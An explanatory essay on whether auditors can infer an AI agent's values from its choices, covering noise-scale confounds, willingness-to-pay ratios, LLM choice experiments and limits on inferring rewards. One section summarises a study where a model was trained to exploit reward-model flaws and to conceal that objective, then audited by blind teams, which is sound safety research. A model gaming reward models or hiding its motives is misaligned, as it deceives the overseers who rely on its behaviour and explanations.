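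The weight on sustainability is misleading because it probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant answers, not indifference to the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Indifference would also be surprising, since 75% of the annotators identify as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The preference for sexual content on LMArena has better support. The researchers tested whether users chose these responses only because the alternative was a refusal, in which case the two features would be correlated. The effect remained when they controlled for refusals, and it didn't change when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the dataset). An auditor can therefore reject refusals as the whole explanation, though other omitted features could still contribute.

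A weight can be useful to a developer even if it doesn't reflect what annotators value, because a reward model trained on the data may learn the same correlation. Movva and colleagues reversed the annotators' choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where a feature for refusing harmful requests was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no loss of general performance.

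### Named features in AI shoppers' choices

Allouah and colleagues could control the features because they built a mock online shop, where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one of eight products on a page. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, assigning positions and tags at random and randomly changing prices, ratings and review counts. Because these features varied independently, the differences between products spanned every direction except the free constants for rows and columns. Their choice model also included a constant for each product, which absorbed fixed qualities such as brand.

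The model uses the logarithm of price, so changing from dollars to cents would add the same amount to every product's log price and would not change the weight on price. The weight on ratings does depend on units, and would halve on a ten-point scale. Dividing it by the size of the weight on price gives the rise in log price that one extra star offsets. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars offsets a price rise of exp(0.1 × 4.91/1.62) − 1, or about 35%.

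| Model | Weight on log price | Weight per star | Price rise offset by 0.1 stars | Price rise offset by an "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.62 | 4.91 | 35% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.61 | 8.30 | 67% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.19 | 5.39 | 28% | 138% |

The data fix the signs of the weights, and all three language models favour lower prices and higher ratings. The data also fix the exchange rates between price and rating, given the additive model and the prompt, which asked for a product that would suit a typical person. The raw weights are a poor basis for comparing language models. Gemini has a larger weight on ratings than Claude but would pay less for an extra 0.1 stars, because its weight on price is also larger.

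The sizes of the weights are less certain. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the models listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. With eight listings, the fitted weights imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the higher-rated one about a quarter of the time, but it did so about 85% of the time. Either the model weights ratings more heavily when nothing else differs, or its choices are less noisy when the products are alike.

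## Can the size of a weight be separated from the noise in the agent's choices?

An auditor can't easily tell larger weights from less noisy choices. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are β × (θ·Δ), where θ is the vector of weights, Δ is the difference between the two options' features, and β is higher when choices are less noisy. The two are hard to separate because β and θ appear only as a product.

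Suppose one agent has weights of 2 on safety and 1 on speed, with β = 1. Another has weights of 4 and 2, with β = 0.5.

| The option on offer is | Log-odds, weights (2, 1), β = 1 | Log-odds, weights (4, 2), β = 0.5 | Both agents choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit safer | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 88% |
| One unit faster | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 73% |
| One unit safer and one unit slower | 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 | 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 | 73% |

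The two agents have the same choice probabilities in every comparison, so an auditor can determine the products βθ, here (2, 1), but not β or θ separately. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards from how competing agents play, describes this as an ambiguity between a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational agent playing for high stakes.

Statistical software can hide the role of β, the consistency of the agent's choices. Logistic regression output lists one coefficient per feature and omits β, which is set to 1. Models of consumer demand use the same normalisation as standard, as *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) explains. Most current Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning require the designer to choose β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In that paper's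 experiments in small grid worlds, the method performed better with few demonstrations when β was set for a less consistent agent than the real one, which suggests that good performance is a poor guide to the true β.

### Which model cares more about harm?

Suppose an auditor fits weights to the choices of two models, with β set to 1 for both. Model A's weights are 4 on avoiding a unit of harm and 2 on saving a euro, and model B's are 3 and 1. A has the larger weight on harm, but it would pay at most €2 to avoid a unit of harm (4/2), while B would pay up to €3 (3/1).

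The claim "A cares more about harm" is therefore undefined until the auditor says what harm is being compared with. If both models also have a weight of 1 on saving an hour, A would accept a delay of up to four hours to avoid a unit of harm, and B would accept up to three. So A cares more about harm when it is measured in hours, and B cares more when it is measured in euros. Neither comparison depends on β, which cancels in the ratios.

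The larger coefficient means that A avoids harm more reliably. When two options differ only by one unit of harm, A chooses the less harmful one 98% of the time and B does so 95% of the time. An auditor can report this difference in reliability as a fact, but it isn't evidence that B is less concerned about harm, because B's choices may just be noisier. If B's β were really 0.5, its weights would be 6 and 2.

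Comparing two versions of one model raises the same problem. If every fitted weight doubles after an update, the new version may value everything twice as much, or it may choose more consistently. For a model that answers with a single token, a developer can double the fitted weights without retraining by halving the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. An auditor could then report that the model's weight on safety had doubled when only the temperature had changed.

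### Comparing groups of people

Sociologists have the same difficulty when they compare groups. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) uses the example of 301 male and 177 female biochemists working as assistant professors at US universities. In a logistic regression, each additional article raised a man's odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, so men seemed to get more credit for their publications.

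Allison offers another explanation. Suppose each scientist has an unobserved score, and promotion follows when the score passes a threshold:

score = α·x + σε

Here x is the list of the scientist's features, α their true effects, ε random noise and σ the size of that noise. A logistic regression can estimate only α/σ. If unmeasured factors mattered more in women's careers, σ would be larger for women and all their coefficients would be smaller, even if articles had the same true effect for both sexes. In the example, every coefficient is smaller for women, by 14% to 75%.

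Allison's proposed remedy is to assume that some of the true effects are the same in both groups. The analyst can then use the ratio of the fitted coefficients for those features to find the ratio of the noise, and rescale the other coefficients. Once Allison allowed for different noise, the difference in the effect of articles was no longer statistically significant.

This remedy amounts to choosing a common unit for the weights. If an auditor assumes that two models value a euro equally and rescales their other weights to match, the result is the same as dividing each model's weights by its weight on cost. The choice of unit can reverse the result. In Allison's data, working in a more prestigious department lowers the chance of promotion, and an extra article makes up for 0.17 points of prestige for men and 0.09 for women. But measured in the selectivity of the person's undergraduate college,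 an extra article is worth 0.34 points for men and 0.62 for women. The selectivity figure for women is unreliable because the coefficient is smaller than its standard error. Better data would fix that, but the analyst would still have to choose a unit.

No version of the remedy can detect a difference that scales every effect by the same proportion. If every true effect were 40% smaller for women than for men, the data would look exactly as if women's careers were noisier. The signs of the effects can still be compared between groups, because a difference in noise can't reverse them.

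Kuha and Mills (2017) reply in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models* that most researchers can ignore the problem because they care about the observed outcome, not a hidden score behind it. This reply works for audit claims about behaviour. In *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, Long and Mustillo (2018) compare groups by predicted probabilities, which the scale of the coefficients doesn't affect. An auditor can do the same by putting both models in the same situations and reporting how often each picks the safer option.

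The reply doesn't work for claims about values. Kuha and Mills themselves list utility in models of choice among the cases where the hidden quantity matters. They also point out that different assumptions for fixing the scale can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates, so an auditor can't defend one of these assumptions by showing that the model fits.

*Logistic regression* (2009) warns that two audits of the same model can also disagree for this reason if one audit omits a feature, even a feature unrelated to the others. Suppose an agent has weights of 1 on harm and 0.5 on cost, and the omitted feature adds or subtracts 2 at random. The fitted weights fall to about 0.45 and 0.21, but their ratio barely changes, from 2 to 2.1.

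### Where ratios fail

Economists call the ratio of two weights a marginal rate of substitution. If the denominator is the weight on money, the ratio is a willingness to pay. A standard example, which *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) uses, is a traveller's value of time, the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. (In medical diagnosis, the corresponding ratio sets the cost of a missed disease against that of a false alarm.)

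Taking the ratio of two weights cancels β but leaves every other problem with the weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that the ratio of the time and cost coefficients gives a value of time only if both features are unrelated to whatever the model leaves out.

A ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose an agent has a weight of 2 on avoiding a unit of harm and an estimated weight of 0.1 on saving a euro, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The best estimate is that the agent would pay €20 to avoid a unit of harm. But as the weight on saving a euro falls from 0.3 towards zero, the ratio grows from about €7 towards infinity. If the weight is below zero, the ratio is negative, which would mean the agent prefers spending money to saving it. The auditor can instead invert the ratio and report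 that saving a euro is worth as much to the agent as avoiding 0.05 units of harm, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15.

The average of a ratio between two weights can be meaningless. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how many tokens of material payoff an agent would exchange for one unit of environmental benefit. Its prior treats every division of weight among three considerations as equally likely, so even before any data are included, this exchange rate has a median of 1 and an infinite mean. The paper reports medians.

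β cancels from the ratio of two weights only if it is the same in every choice. Suppose an agent's weights are 4 per unit of harm and 2 per euro of cost, and the auditor observes choices between options that differ only in harm or only in cost. If harm is harder to judge, β might be 0.5 for the harm choices and 1 for the cost choices. The auditor would then fit weights of 2 and 2, and report that the agent would pay €1 to avoid a unit of harm when it would actually pay €2.

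Kuha and Mills show that noise that varies between situations can even reverse the sign of an inferred weight. Suppose inspecting a parcel is worth 2 more to the courier than delivering it unchecked, or 2.5 more if the parcel is fragile. Suppose also that the courier's choices are noisier for fragile parcels, with β falling from 1 to 0.5. The courier will then inspect 88% of ordinary parcels but only 78% of fragile ones, and an auditor who assumes constant noise will conclude that fragility makes an inspection less valuable to the courier.

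Direct trade-offs are safer because the auditor only has to find the price at which the agent accepts half the time, and doesn't need to know how noisy the choices around that price are. If the auditor offers to remove a unit of harm at various prices, the agent with weights of 4 and 2 will accept half the time at €2, whatever β is, because θ·Δ is zero at that price.

### What would a language model pay for a better hotel room?

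Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three language models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 dilemmas offered two rooms that could differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, mini bar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The researchers fitted a logit model to each language model's choices and divided the weights by the weight on price. These are the results for club access, with coefficients per standard deviation of each feature:

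| Model | Coefficient on club access | Coefficient on price | Willingness to pay for club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Ranking the models by coefficient gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by willingness to pay. An auditor who read only the first column would say that Gemini cares most about the club, by a factor of five over Llama. In money, it cares least. (An earlier study of human guests put the figure at HK$437.)

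A logit model treats anything its features don't explain as noise, so there can be noise even though the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the answers. The features explained Gemini's choices best, with a pseudo-R² of 0.92 against 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama, and Gemini had the largest coefficient on every feature. Its large coefficients therefore partly reflect how well a weighted sum describes its choices. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and repeated the dilemmas ten times, willingness to pay stayed broadly similar, as expected if extra randomness shrinks all the weights by the same proportion.

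Other changes did move the ratios. Swapping the two rooms changed the figures for club access to HK$1,529, HK$1,473 and HK$725, which left the models in the same order. Cutting the original prompt's description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails had a larger effect, roughly halving every model's willingness to pay. The figures therefore reflect the particular prompt as much as the value of club access.

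The study also shows how estimates of willingness to pay fail when the weight on price is close to zero, infinite or positive. When told that the user's company was paying for everything, Gemini appeared willing to pay HK$92,562 a night for club access, because price hardly mattered to its choices. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always took the cheapest room. Price then predicts every choice, so the best-fitting weight on price is infinite, and the data give at most an upper limit on what Gemini would pay for anything else. When the researchers added three examples of expensive choices to the prompt about the company paying, the weight on price became positive and every estimated willingness to pay became negative. Reusens and colleagues sensibly treat this as a failure of the method and don't report the values as preferences.

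### Can an auditor read the utilities directly?

An economist studying people sees only their choices, but anyone can compute the exact probability of each answer from an open-weight language model, which might seem to separate the size of a weight from the noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used these probabilities to measure attitudes to risk in 12 models. Each model chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return of m% and a standard deviation of s%, by answering with a single token, A or B. A language model picks a token with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the token's logit (an internal score) and T is the sampling temperature. This is the Boltzmann formula, so an auditor doesn't have to assume that the formula describes these answers.

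They then describe the logits with the formula

u = κ(m − ρR) + constant, where R = m² + s²

ρ measures risk aversion, and κ converts the value of a portfolio into logits. The researchers read the logits of seven open-weight models directly, with no sampling error, and estimated κ and ρ for five proprietary models from repeated answers.

Even exact probabilities don't give the strength of a preference. Choices depend on κ/T. Buchanan and Foster set T to 1, but κ still combines how much a model values a portfolio with how consistently it acts on that value. Their estimates of κ range from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. This doesn't mean that Gemma cares about returns nearly 40 times as much, because a logit is a unit of consistency. At T = 1, one more logit multiplies the odds of a choice by 2.7.

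Risk aversion, ρ, is a ratio of two fitted weights, so κ cancels. It was positive for all 12 models and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Gemma and Llama differ on a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation. Gemma's ρ is 0.0045, which makes the riskier portfolio better by 1.4 on the scale m − ρR, and Gemma would choose it about 90% of the time. Llama's ρ is 0.0091, which makes the safer portfolio better by 4.3, about three times Gemma's gap, but Llama would choose it only 54% of the time.

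Developers can set the scale, κ, separately from risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion but with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4, and then measured κ at 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99.

The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on irrelevant details such as the labels. When A and B were the same portfolio, several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave almost all the probability to one label. To correct for this, the researchers presented each pair in both orders. If label A adds a to the log-odds and the portfolio adds d, the two orders give a + d and a − d, and half the difference is d.

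An option's position affects the choice most when the options are close in value. The open-weight models never chose by position when one portfolio was better on both counts, but they did in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and in 42% of pairs that the researchers had matched for utility. An auditor looking for the trade-off at which a model splits its choices evenly is therefore testing where position matters most, and should always present each pair in both orders.

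In another test, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two. Gemma 4 scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, where 1 means no change. The score depends partly on κ, because the same shift in utility moves the log-odds further in a model with a large κ. Some of Gemma's poor result may therefore reflect its κ, but probably not all of it. Among the three trained copies, the score fell from 0.95 at κ = 1 to 0.50 at κ = 4, and this effect alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80.

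Ratios also changed with the prompt. Ministral 3 8B was the most risk-averse model in the main experiment, with ρ = 0.0114, but two rewordings of the question each lowered its ρ to 0.0043, slightly below Gemma 4's. When four models explained their reasoning before answering, κ, the fitted weight on returns, rose in all four, while risk aversion rose in two and fell in two. An auditor who looked only at κ would have concluded that reasoning gave every model a stronger preference for returns.

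### Fixing the scale with anchors

Perhaps a reward model could learn the noise from the data instead of assuming it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which is larger when annotators disagree more. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

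where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every r. Learning the noise therefore brings back the ambiguity that the Bradley–Terry model avoids by fixing it.

Their solution is to collect a different kind of data. Besides comparing responses, someone judges each response on its own against two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, such as "acceptable" and "good". If a response passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, z = Φ⁻¹(q), then

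z₁ = (r − t₁)/s and z₂ = (r − t₂)/s

These are two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of judgements call acceptable and 50% call good has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If only 69% call a second response acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is 0.5, so r is still 1 but s is 2. Annotators comparing the two responses would split evenly, and that comparison alone wouldn't show that opinions differ more about the second.

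The thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale by convention, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. Moving the upper threshold from 1 to 10 would multiply every r and s by 10. Rewards from two models are comparable only if the thresholds mean the same thing for both. If model A labels a response "good" more readily than model B does, A's higher rewards may only reflect a lower standard.

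Existing preference datasets often lack such judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them from scores given by another reward model or an AI judge, setting the thresholds at chosen percentiles of those scores. This improved reward models on four datasets where annotators often disagree. But the unit of reward then comes from the system that supplied the scores, so an auditor who compared weights in that unit would also have to justify that system's scale.

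## Can behaviour separate what an agent wants from what it believes and how well it plans?

So far the auditor has assumed a rule that turns rewards into choices, usually the Boltzmann formula. If that rule is unknown too, a log of choices supports hardly any claim about what the agent wants. Suppose a courier robot requests an inspection on every job. It may value inspected deliveries and plan well, or it may dislike them and plan so badly that it always picks the route it likes least.

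Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They define a planner as any function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R explain the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's exact policy and environment, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

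Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. If the auditor allows every planner, the data can't determine any claim about the reward alone, even the claim that the courier prefers the inspected route, which survived potential shaping. Observing the agent in more environments need not help, since the planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

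*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information: the planner and reward together contain more information than the policy. Its assumption that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward is too optimistic. With a known Boltzmann planner, rewards that differ only by potential shaping produce the same policy, and if the known planner ignores rewards, every reward does.

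### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that fit any policy. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and all the rewards have the opposite sign. An indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, which is zero everywhere. For the courier that always requests inspections, they give:

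| Planner | Reward for requesting an inspection | Reward for delivering unchecked | What an audit might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | The courier likes requesting inspections |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | The courier dislikes requesting inspections |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The courier wants nothing |

A mistake between these could be costly for anyone who acts on the inferred reward. The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the best achievable return minus the return that π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

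max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy π, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of M, the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward. Suppose R is a reward that allows a regret of M. With returns measured under R, the regret of π under R is the best return minus the return of π, and its regret under −R is the return of π minus the worst return. These regrets add up to the best return minus the worst, which is M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

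For example, suppose a second robot must choose between two routes on the courier's behalf, one worth 1 and the other −1. Choosing the wrong route has a regret of 2. If the robot doesn't know which route is which, tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and no policy guarantees less. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a large regret is likely. Any good reason to favour R over −R would lower the robot's expected regret.

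### Does simplicity rule them out?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest pair that fits doesn't help an auditor, even though these explanations look contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. If applying a planner to a reward takes 50 bits of code, and turning the policy into any one of these pairs takes another 50, all three are within 100 bits of the simplest pair that fits.

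If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p reverses the sign of every reward before using it. This opposite explanation is also about as simple, because its program needs only two extra minus signs. For a one-step choice under the Boltzmann model, −p is the same formula with a negative β. The auditor must therefore assume that β is positive to conclude from a 69% inspection rate that the courier values the inspected route more.

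Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could balance the complexity by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

### Weak points in the argument

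The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the true planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as inserting a minus sign add at most c bits to a program, for a c that seems low enough. This definition is vague, but that is not a serious weakness, because ordinary programming languages meet it and an auditor who chose a language to make one answer short would be assuming that answer.

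More seriously, similar lengths don't imply similar probabilities. If each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, a difference of 10 bits makes the shorter one about 1,000 times as likely. This helps little in choosing between an explanation and its opposite, because a program that minimises losses is about as short as one that maximises gains, and which is shorter may depend on notation. But it does matter whether a sensible explanation is slightly shorter or much longer than the three pairs in the table.

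Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally that it is much longer for people, because a sensible account of human biases contains a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating desires from biases.

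These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour it explains. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might well work by representing their desires and biases, and then the sensible explanation would be the simplest. The same reasoning would count against using simplicity to choose between laws in physics, where a "law" that merely lists everything that happens is only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events. The conjecture therefore remains open, but the problem of opposites doesn't depend on it.

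### What a few assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observations alone cannot supply. People make these assumptions whenever they judge what someone else wants.

An auditor can make two such assumptions. The first, that the agent is more likely to choose what it values more, rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent planners. The second, that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of cost and delay, usually rules out the greedy pair too, because a reward for "doing whatever the courier does" is not such a sum. The auditor can then use the methods for known planners again, but should state both assumptions with the result.

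It is harder to tell a preference from a bias. Buchanan and Foster treated language models' preference for one label as an error and averaged it out, which is sensible for portfolios. But a model that favours the first of several search results may be making the same error, or it may be relying on the search engine's ranking.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes how a few labelled examples might settle such cases. On the optimistic view, an algorithm told that anchoring is a bias, and that people are at least weakly rational, would be better able to interpret psychology papers and other writing, and would learn the remaining distinctions from them. On the pessimistic view, the categories overlap too much. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste and quite unlike biases such as hindsight bias, so an algorithm could classify the labelled examples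 correctly and still make large errors elsewhere. For now, an auditor should probably list each effect they have counted as a bias, so that readers can disagree.

### Learning the planner or looking it up

An auditor could also try to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early attempt, in which a flexible planner starts close to Boltzmann-rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. That starting point is a normative assumption. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) found significant practical challenges when they learned the planner and the reward in separate steps.

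Learning how an agent plans is easier when its rewards are known. Developers could train copies of an AI system on rewards they have chosen and record how each reward changes behaviour. Nobody has such data for people, but the auditor would still have to assume that the system under audit turns rewards into behaviour the same way the copies do.

An AI system's developer can also look up facts that would be hidden in a person:

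- **The sampling rule** shows how the system turns its internal scores into choices. It doesn't show what the scores measure, so a language model's token probabilities can follow the Boltzmann formula exactly without its scores being values.
- **The architecture** can settle the matter if the system has an explicit reward model and returns the highest-scoring draft. Most language models have no separate component for either planning or rewards.
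- **The training reward** shows what the developers rewarded, but several objectives may earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour afterwards.

Reading an agent's code can distinguish between explanations that fit its choices equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand those two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, her program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob, her program might estimate that chance from his confidence and call if it is below 50%. Both programs call, but anyone who can read the code can see which one Alice is running. This works only if the variable labelled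 as the chance of winning actually represents that chance, and the same caution applies to the labels researchers give to features inside a neural network.

### An audit of a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* tested what access to internals and training data adds to an audit. Researchers listed 52 fictional flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-generated documents that described these flaws as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and trained it not to admit why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

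The model's recipes could reflect either a taste for chocolate or a desire for high scores combined with a belief that chocolate earns them. The model's exploitation of five flaws it was not trained to exploit helps to separate these explanations, because 47 learned habits would not predict it. But the researchers could use this evidence only because they knew which flaws they had trained the model to exploit. An outside auditor who saw all 52 behaviours would not know which five were informative.

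Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three identified the objective and listed the flaws, and only the team without access to the training data failed. The successful teams all found the few documents that described the flaws. In the fastest team, one researcher found them in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal representations into more readable features.

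Anthropic found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same prompt, worked as well as reading the model's internals with the autoencoder. The autoencoder did better when researchers started from a strange recipe. A search for similar documents found only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

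That last test is the strongest evidence, since it links a behaviour to a specific internal cause. It identifies an objective, but doesn't measure its weight against others, such as giving the user a good recipe. The setting was also favourable, because a small part of the training data explained the whole objective. That may not happen with objectives that nobody planted. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

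### Which errors about the planner are harmless?

Auditors will rarely know the planner exactly, so they need to know which errors in their model of it they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to an error if every reward an auditor could infer despite the error is equivalent to the true reward. Their stricter standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and their weaker one requires only the same optimal policies.

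| The auditor's error | What it does to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| Wrong bonus for randomness in a maximum-causal-entropy agent | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| Assuming Boltzmann noise when the agent follows another formula, but takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | It has the right optimal policies but may rank others wrongly |
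| Assuming that the agent is always optimal when it isn't | It may have the wrong optimal policies |
| Wrong discount | It may have the wrong optimal policies, however small the error |
| Wrong transition probabilities | It may have the wrong optimal policies, however small the error |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward. This requires β to be the same in every choice.

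A small error in the assumed discount can produce rewards that fit the courier's behaviour but reverse its preference when used with the true discount. Suppose the true discount is 0.9, and an auditor assumes 0.89. The auditor might infer rewards of 1 for an unchecked delivery, 90.8 for an inspection request and −100 for delivering an inspected parcel. With the assumed discount, the inspected route is worth 90.8 − 0.89 × 100 = 1.8, which fits the 69% inspection rate perfectly. With the true discount, it is worth only 0.8, less than an unchecked delivery. Another courier run with these rewards and the true discount would skip the inspections that the first one prefers.

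This example needs huge rewards that nearly cancel. If the auditor knows β and limits every reward to between −2 and 2, an error of 0.01 in the discount changes the value of the inspected route by at most 0.02. But if β is unknown, the limit doesn't help, because dividing the three rewards by 100 and multiplying β by 100 doesn't change the predicted choices. A short list of features could exclude rewards that cancel in this way.

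Skalse and Abate also prove that if a behavioural model's policy changes continuously with the reward, the model is not robust to small errors in the observed policy. Their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent, so the result is less worrying in practice. If a courier inspects 50.1% of its parcels and the auditor records 49.9%, the auditor will infer the opposite preference, but the courier's real preference is very weak.

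### Beliefs as part of the planner

An agent's beliefs also affect how it turns rewards into actions. If the courier believes that 95% of customers are at home when only 80% are, it plans with the wrong transition probabilities. An auditor who assumes that the courier plans with the correct probabilities then has the wrong model of the agent, and may infer a badly wrong reward.

When people explain an agent's behaviour, they consider false beliefs and inconsistency as well as preferences. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choices among places to eat without knowing its preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. They mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than inconsistency over time. A statistical model that included the same possibilities produced the same top three kinds of explanation.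 This shows that the model's inferences were much like people's, but not that either correctly identified the agent's real reason.

Medical diagnosis makes the confound easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, c_FN the cost of missing an illness and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. A doctor who minimises expected cost will diagnose illness when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

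When a language model is undecided about whether to diagnose illness, c_FN/c_FP = (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of illness it believes, and c_FN and c_FP are the weights it gives to a missed illness and a false alarm. If the model starts diagnosing illness when the true probability is 20%, it seems to give a missed illness four times the weight of a false alarm. But if it believes that those patients have a 50% chance of being ill, it gives the two errors equal weight. The diagnoses are the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell them apart without knowing what the model believes.

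### Measuring beliefs and costs separately

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate what models want from what they believe by asking the models for their beliefs. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, using cases covering structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. In one prompt, a model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If a model said it couldn't decide, the researchers counted that as deferring the diagnosis.

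They then fitted a logit model with three costs, for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals. Choices don't determine the overall scale of the costs, so they reported the ratios of the other two costs to the cost of a false alarm. Choices do determine these ratios if the logit model is right, the stated probabilities are the model's real beliefs and the choices vary enough. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which put the relative cost of deferral close to zero.

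The researchers also asked each model for the costs directly, once for the condition in general and once for particular patients. They scored each set of costs by how often the cheapest action, given the model's beliefs, matched its actual decision:

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own estimate supplied | Inferred costs, reference probability supplied |
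|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

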